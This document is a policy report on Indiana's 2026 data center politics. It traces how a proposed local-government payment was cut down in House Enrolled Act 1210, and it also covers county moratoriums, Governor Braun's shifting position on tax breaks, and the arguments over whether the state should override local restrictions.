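Governor Mike Braun helped Meta break ground in Lebanon on February 11, 2026. By then six Indiana counties had adopted data center moratoriums. The state could recruit companies and exempt them from sales tax, but it needed counties and cities to let them build. That winter, Republican lawmakers tried to encourage approval by giving local governments a payment from each new data center.

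### How the payment shrank

Ed Soliday, the state representative who wrote the 2019 sales tax exemption, proposed in January that data centers pay local governments 1% of the sales tax they save on equipment. The money could appeal to governments that lost revenue in the 2025 property tax overhaul, according to Axios' *As another data center stalls, Indiana lawmakers try to sweeten the pot*. The House passed the proposal on February 2 as part of House Bill 1333.

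Axios described it as a 1% sales tax, which would have raised about 14 times as much, but Soliday's example supports the smaller figure. According to Davies (2026), in *That 1% incentive to encourage data center approvals*, Soliday expected a data center in Hammond to spend $5 billion on equipment every five years and pay $3.5 million. That is 1% of the $350 million the company would save in sales tax.

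The idea then moved into House Bill 1210, a tax bill of more than 400 pages. On February 24 the Senate passed a version that required data centers to pay at least 1% of the full cost of both equipment and electricity. Soliday estimated that one data center could pay $70 million over a few years, which he thought was too much. Lobbyists for data center companies objected in private meetings with legislators. On February 27 both chambers approved a final version with no payment on equipment and a much smaller one on electricity. Legislators never discussed the changes in public, Davies reported. Braun signed the bill on March 12.

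| Version | Payment to local government | On $1 billion of equipment | On $500 million of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, February 2 | 1% of sales tax saved on equipment | $700,000 | Nothing |
| Senate, February 24 | At least 1% of the cost of equipment and electricity | At least $10 million | At least $5 million |
| Final, February 27 | At most 1% of sales tax saved on electricity | Nothing | At most $350,000 |

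### What House Enrolled Act 1210 requires

The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1210* (2026) requires a company that uses the state's sales tax exemption to pay the county or city "not more than one percent" of the sales and use tax it avoids on its electricity bills. The payments continue for as long as the exemption lasts, which can be 50 years. The county or city decides how to spend the money.

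A company that buys $1 billion of exempt equipment saves $70 million in sales tax and owes local government nothing in return. If it spent $1 billion on electricity, it would owe local government at most $700,000, or 70 cents per $1,000 spent. The act sets no minimum, so a company and a county could apparently agree on a payment close to zero.

The legislature's summary of the bill, reproduced on BillSponsor's *Indiana House Bill 1210*, says an agreement with local officials is required before using the exemption. The section itself mentions "the agreement" only when identifying which government receives the money. It doesn't state whether the agreement must be in writing, what it must contain or who decides the percentage.

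Franklin County's August draft filled part of this gap by calling for a written agreement. This would be signed separately from any voluntary community-benefit agreement, which the county could not require for approval. The draft refers to the state law for the contribution instead of setting its own percentage, so the 1% cap in Franklin County also applies only to tax saved on electricity. *Developer Developments* (2026), from the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes the cap more broadly, as 1% of a data center's "retail and use tax savings," but the act does not include savings on equipment.

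The act covers a company only if the local government issues the permit for the data center after June 30, 2026, and the state also issues the exemption certificate after that date. Amazon therefore owes nothing for its existing buildings near New Carlisle. It is less clear whether the act covers the three projects that Indianapolis exempted from its moratorium. The development commission approved the Metrobloks and Sabey projects before the cutoff and the DC Blox project after it, but in August all three still needed permits to start construction. If those are the permits the act refers to, each company would owe the payment unless it already had its state certificate by the end of June.

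### Whether the money has changed any decisions

There is no sign that the payment has persuaded a county or city to approve a data center. At least 30 counties had restrictions on July 6, five days after the act took effect, and by October 21 more than half of the state's counties did, Cassel reported. The number might have grown faster without the payment, but that is unlikely because the amounts are so small.

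The Citizens Action Coalition's calculation for Indiana Michigan Power implies an annual bill of about $123 million for a 250-megawatt data center, the size of Sabey's. The local government would receive at most about $86,000 a year. Metrobloks offered its neighborhood $2.5 million for a project an eighth as expensive, and residents still opposed it.

Representative Craig Snow, the bill's lead sponsor, acknowledged that the final payment was "really just not a lot" and doubted it would "move the needle." He called it the start of a framework. Amy Krieg of Accelerate Indiana Municipalities, which represents cities and towns at the legislature, welcomed the chance of extra revenue but told Davies that an incentive "can only go so far" when residents also have a say.

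Data center companies argued that they already negotiate payments with local governments and that a mandatory payment would make Indiana less competitive. The Data Center Coalition, their national lobbying group, cited a study it had commissioned, which credited the industry with more than $327 million in state and local tax revenue in Indiana in 2023. Indiana had no hyperscale data centers for most of that year, so the total probably includes taxes paid by suppliers and workers as well as data centers.

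### Governor Braun on local control and tax breaks

Braun has supported data centers throughout 2026 while leaving the decision to local governments. In March his office said the new law gave communities a reason "to take a fresh look" at data centers.

Gov. Mike Braun later said he was surprised that so many counties were considering moratoriums, according to ABC57's *Gov. Mike Braun surprised at amount of data center moratoriums*. The story is undated, but its count of 33 counties with restrictions fits July or early August. Braun said each county should make its own decision. He was also surprised that several had approved data centers, and said small counties needed a big community discussion because a project would "definitely lower property taxes" there. He supports data centers only if companies do not raise their neighbors' utility rates or harm the local water supply.

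On July 23, Braun and 22 other governors signed President Donald Trump's expanded pledge to protect utility customers from the cost of large data centers, as Bonilla Muñiz (2026) reported in *Indiana governor signs Trump data center ratepayer protection pledge*.

Gov. Braun's position on tax breaks became stricter. On August 12 he said Indiana would no longer offer tax abatements to data centers and that the companies should focus on improving communities (Aubrey Hicks, *State and local officials speak on data centers*, 2026). In November, as he began his reelection campaign, he repeated that data centers should not receive local abatements (Inside INdiana Business, *Gov. Braun maintains data center support ahead of reelection announcement*, 2026).

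Braun can't end local abatements or repeal the state's sales tax exemption himself. But his administration negotiates how long each exemption lasts, so he could offer shorter terms.

Some local officials have come to the same view of abatements. Gerber (2026) reports in *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers* that Randy Figg, a St. Joseph County Council member, regrets voting for the tax package for Amazon's New Carlisle campus, one of the most lucrative packages in the state.

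### The case for negotiating

The Indiana Chamber of Commerce, a statewide business group, has welcomed large data centers such as Meta's, WFYI reported. Henderson argued against moratoriums in August, the day after the Indianapolis council voted for one. He wrote that a moratorium leads employers and investors to think a community may be closed for business, and that this reputation will spread beyond data centers. He added that a moratorium turns away responsible developers along with bad ones.

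Henderson wants local leaders to reject bad deals and negotiate good ones. He points to Hobart, where Amazon agreed to pay for the water and sewer infrastructure it needs. He thinks developers worth welcoming would also use little water, pay for their own grid and road improvements, and hire Indiana's construction workers.

Boone County is a counterexample to Henderson's warning about reputation, because its commissioners paused data centers and rezoned land for Eli Lilly at the same meeting. Henderson also gives little weight to timing. A county that negotiates before it has written any standards can end up unable to apply them to projects already filed. His argument is stronger against a long pause or a ban than against a six-month pause to write rules.

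AI companies, labor unions and investors have since started a larger campaign. The American Infrastructure Alliance, a coalition of 20 organizations, began working with Indiana officials in September, according to *Coalition of AI giants, labor unions proposes uniform guardrails* (Gerber, 2026). It opposes local moratoriums and proposes common standards instead. Under these standards, large users would pay their own electricity costs, new projects would meet clear environmental requirements, and companies would make enforceable commitments on costs, water and community benefits.

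In a survey the alliance paid for in August, just over two-thirds of Indiana residents viewed data centers negatively and 17% viewed them positively. Nearly three in four opposed building new ones, while 19% were in favor. The alliance wants more data centers, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the opposition. However, a survey cannot show how people would vote on a particular project with particular benefits.

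### The campaign for moratoriums

Opponents first asked the state to act. Hoosier Action, a community group from southern Indiana, organized the February 24 hearing that drew people from 40 counties to the Indiana State Library. Participants later delivered postcards asking legislators and Braun for stronger regulation. On the day of the hearing, the Senate passed its more generous version of the local payment, which the final version replaced later that week.

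Will Stauffer, an organizer with the group, told Mirror Indy he had never seen an issue with broader support across the political spectrum. He wanted voters to press every candidate in the November elections to regulate data centers.

After the session produced little regulation, campaigners turned to local governments. Twenty-seven organizations called on May 7 for immediate local moratoriums on data center development, permitting and construction, according to the Citizens Action Coalition's *27 Public Interest Organizations Call on Indiana Local Governments* (2026). Signers included the state chapter of the Sierra Club, the Hoosier Environmental Council and groups fighting single projects, such as Protect Franklin Township and Shelby County Citizens Against Data Centers.

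The organizations argued that developers had made about 60 large proposals in two years while few local governments had rules for them. They said a pause would give officials time to study the effects, hear from residents and write rules, "to the extent they decide to allow" data centers. This wording left room for a permanent ban. The organizations also described a moratorium with no end date as an option, which is risky in Indiana after Madison County's 1956 court defeat.

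The coalition counted 13 counties that had already passed a moratorium or ban when it made its appeal. Many more followed that summer, but the pace of new restrictions had been rising since January, so it is hard to tell how much the campaign added.

On June 29, Representative André Carson, an Indianapolis Democrat, joined Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in introducing a national pause, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act (Office of Congressman André Carson, *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill*, 2026). The bill would stop construction of new data centers and upgrades to existing projects until Congress passes AI legislation that protects workers, utility customers and the environment, according to S&P Global (2026). It had not become law by early December.

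### Could the legislature override the counties?

Indiana counties get their zoning power from state law, so the legislature can take some of it back. Faegre Drinker noted that the legislature did so in 2025 for some of the private power plants that data centers favor.

House Bill 1333 would have done something similar for data centers. Besides Soliday's payment, it would have made large developments, including data centers and solar farms, a "permitted use" on farmland with lower-quality soil, so developers could have built there without the usual rezoning or public hearing. A county moratorium or ban apparently would not have applied to that land, though the county would have kept control over better farmland.

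Residents and local officials objected to losing public oversight, and critics did not think a share of the tax savings made up for it, according to the radio station Real Country 106.7. Senator Eric Koch, the bill's Senate sponsor, then announced that the permitted-use language would not move forward. The bill died in committee, but the payment survived in House Bill 1210.

Lawmakers also proposed more regulation. Citizens Action Coalition's *2026 AI Data Center Bill Watch List* (2026) includes bills on nondisclosure agreements, data centers' water use and their effect on electricity rates. One bill the coalition supported, by Democrat Robin Shackleford, would have required the utility commission to study the growth in electricity demand, but it never got past its first reading. Republican Chris Garten wrote the bill on electricity rates, so support for regulation was not limited to Democrats.

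Representative Matt Pierce, a Democrat from Bloomington, expects the conflict to return. He told Davies that the question was whether Republicans would keep looking for a large enough incentive or find a way to site data centers "without local input."

No bill to override the county restrictions appears to have been announced for the 2027 session, which begins in January. House Bill 1406 required two state agencies to report by November 1, for the 2027 session, on what state and local tax incentives for data centers cost and how the centers affect utility bills, water and the environment. Snow, who also wrote that bill, hoped the figures would help create "a better path forward."

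Statewide standards could limit county authority without explicitly overriding it. An op-ed from the Indiana House Democrats, *As Data Centers Grow, Indiana Must Lead, Not React*, argues that local governments need clear guidance from the legislature. The American Infrastructure Alliance also wants uniform rules. If the standards were only a minimum, counties could still add their own setbacks or pause applications. If they were also a maximum, a county could not refuse a project that met them, which would put Marshall County's ban and Shelby County's proposed 40-decibel limit at risk.

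Overriding local restrictions would be politically difficult for the legislature. In late October a majority of the state's voters opposed data centers, though only a small share considered them the most important issue. *Here's where Indiana candidates stand on data centers before Election Day* (Cassel, 2026) reports that legislative candidates disagreed about what to do. Many legislators now represent counties with restrictions, and an override would cancel decisions by local officials from their own party.

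Developers may also have more reason to consider Indiana. The governors or governors-elect of all four bordering states have paused data center sales tax exemptions or want to scale them back, according to Inside INdiana Business' *As neighboring states sour on data centers, will Indiana cash in?* (2026). If Indiana keeps its exemption, its counties could receive more proposals as several of their moratoriums expire. Those in Franklin and Fulton counties are due to end by early March 2027, while the legislature is still in session.
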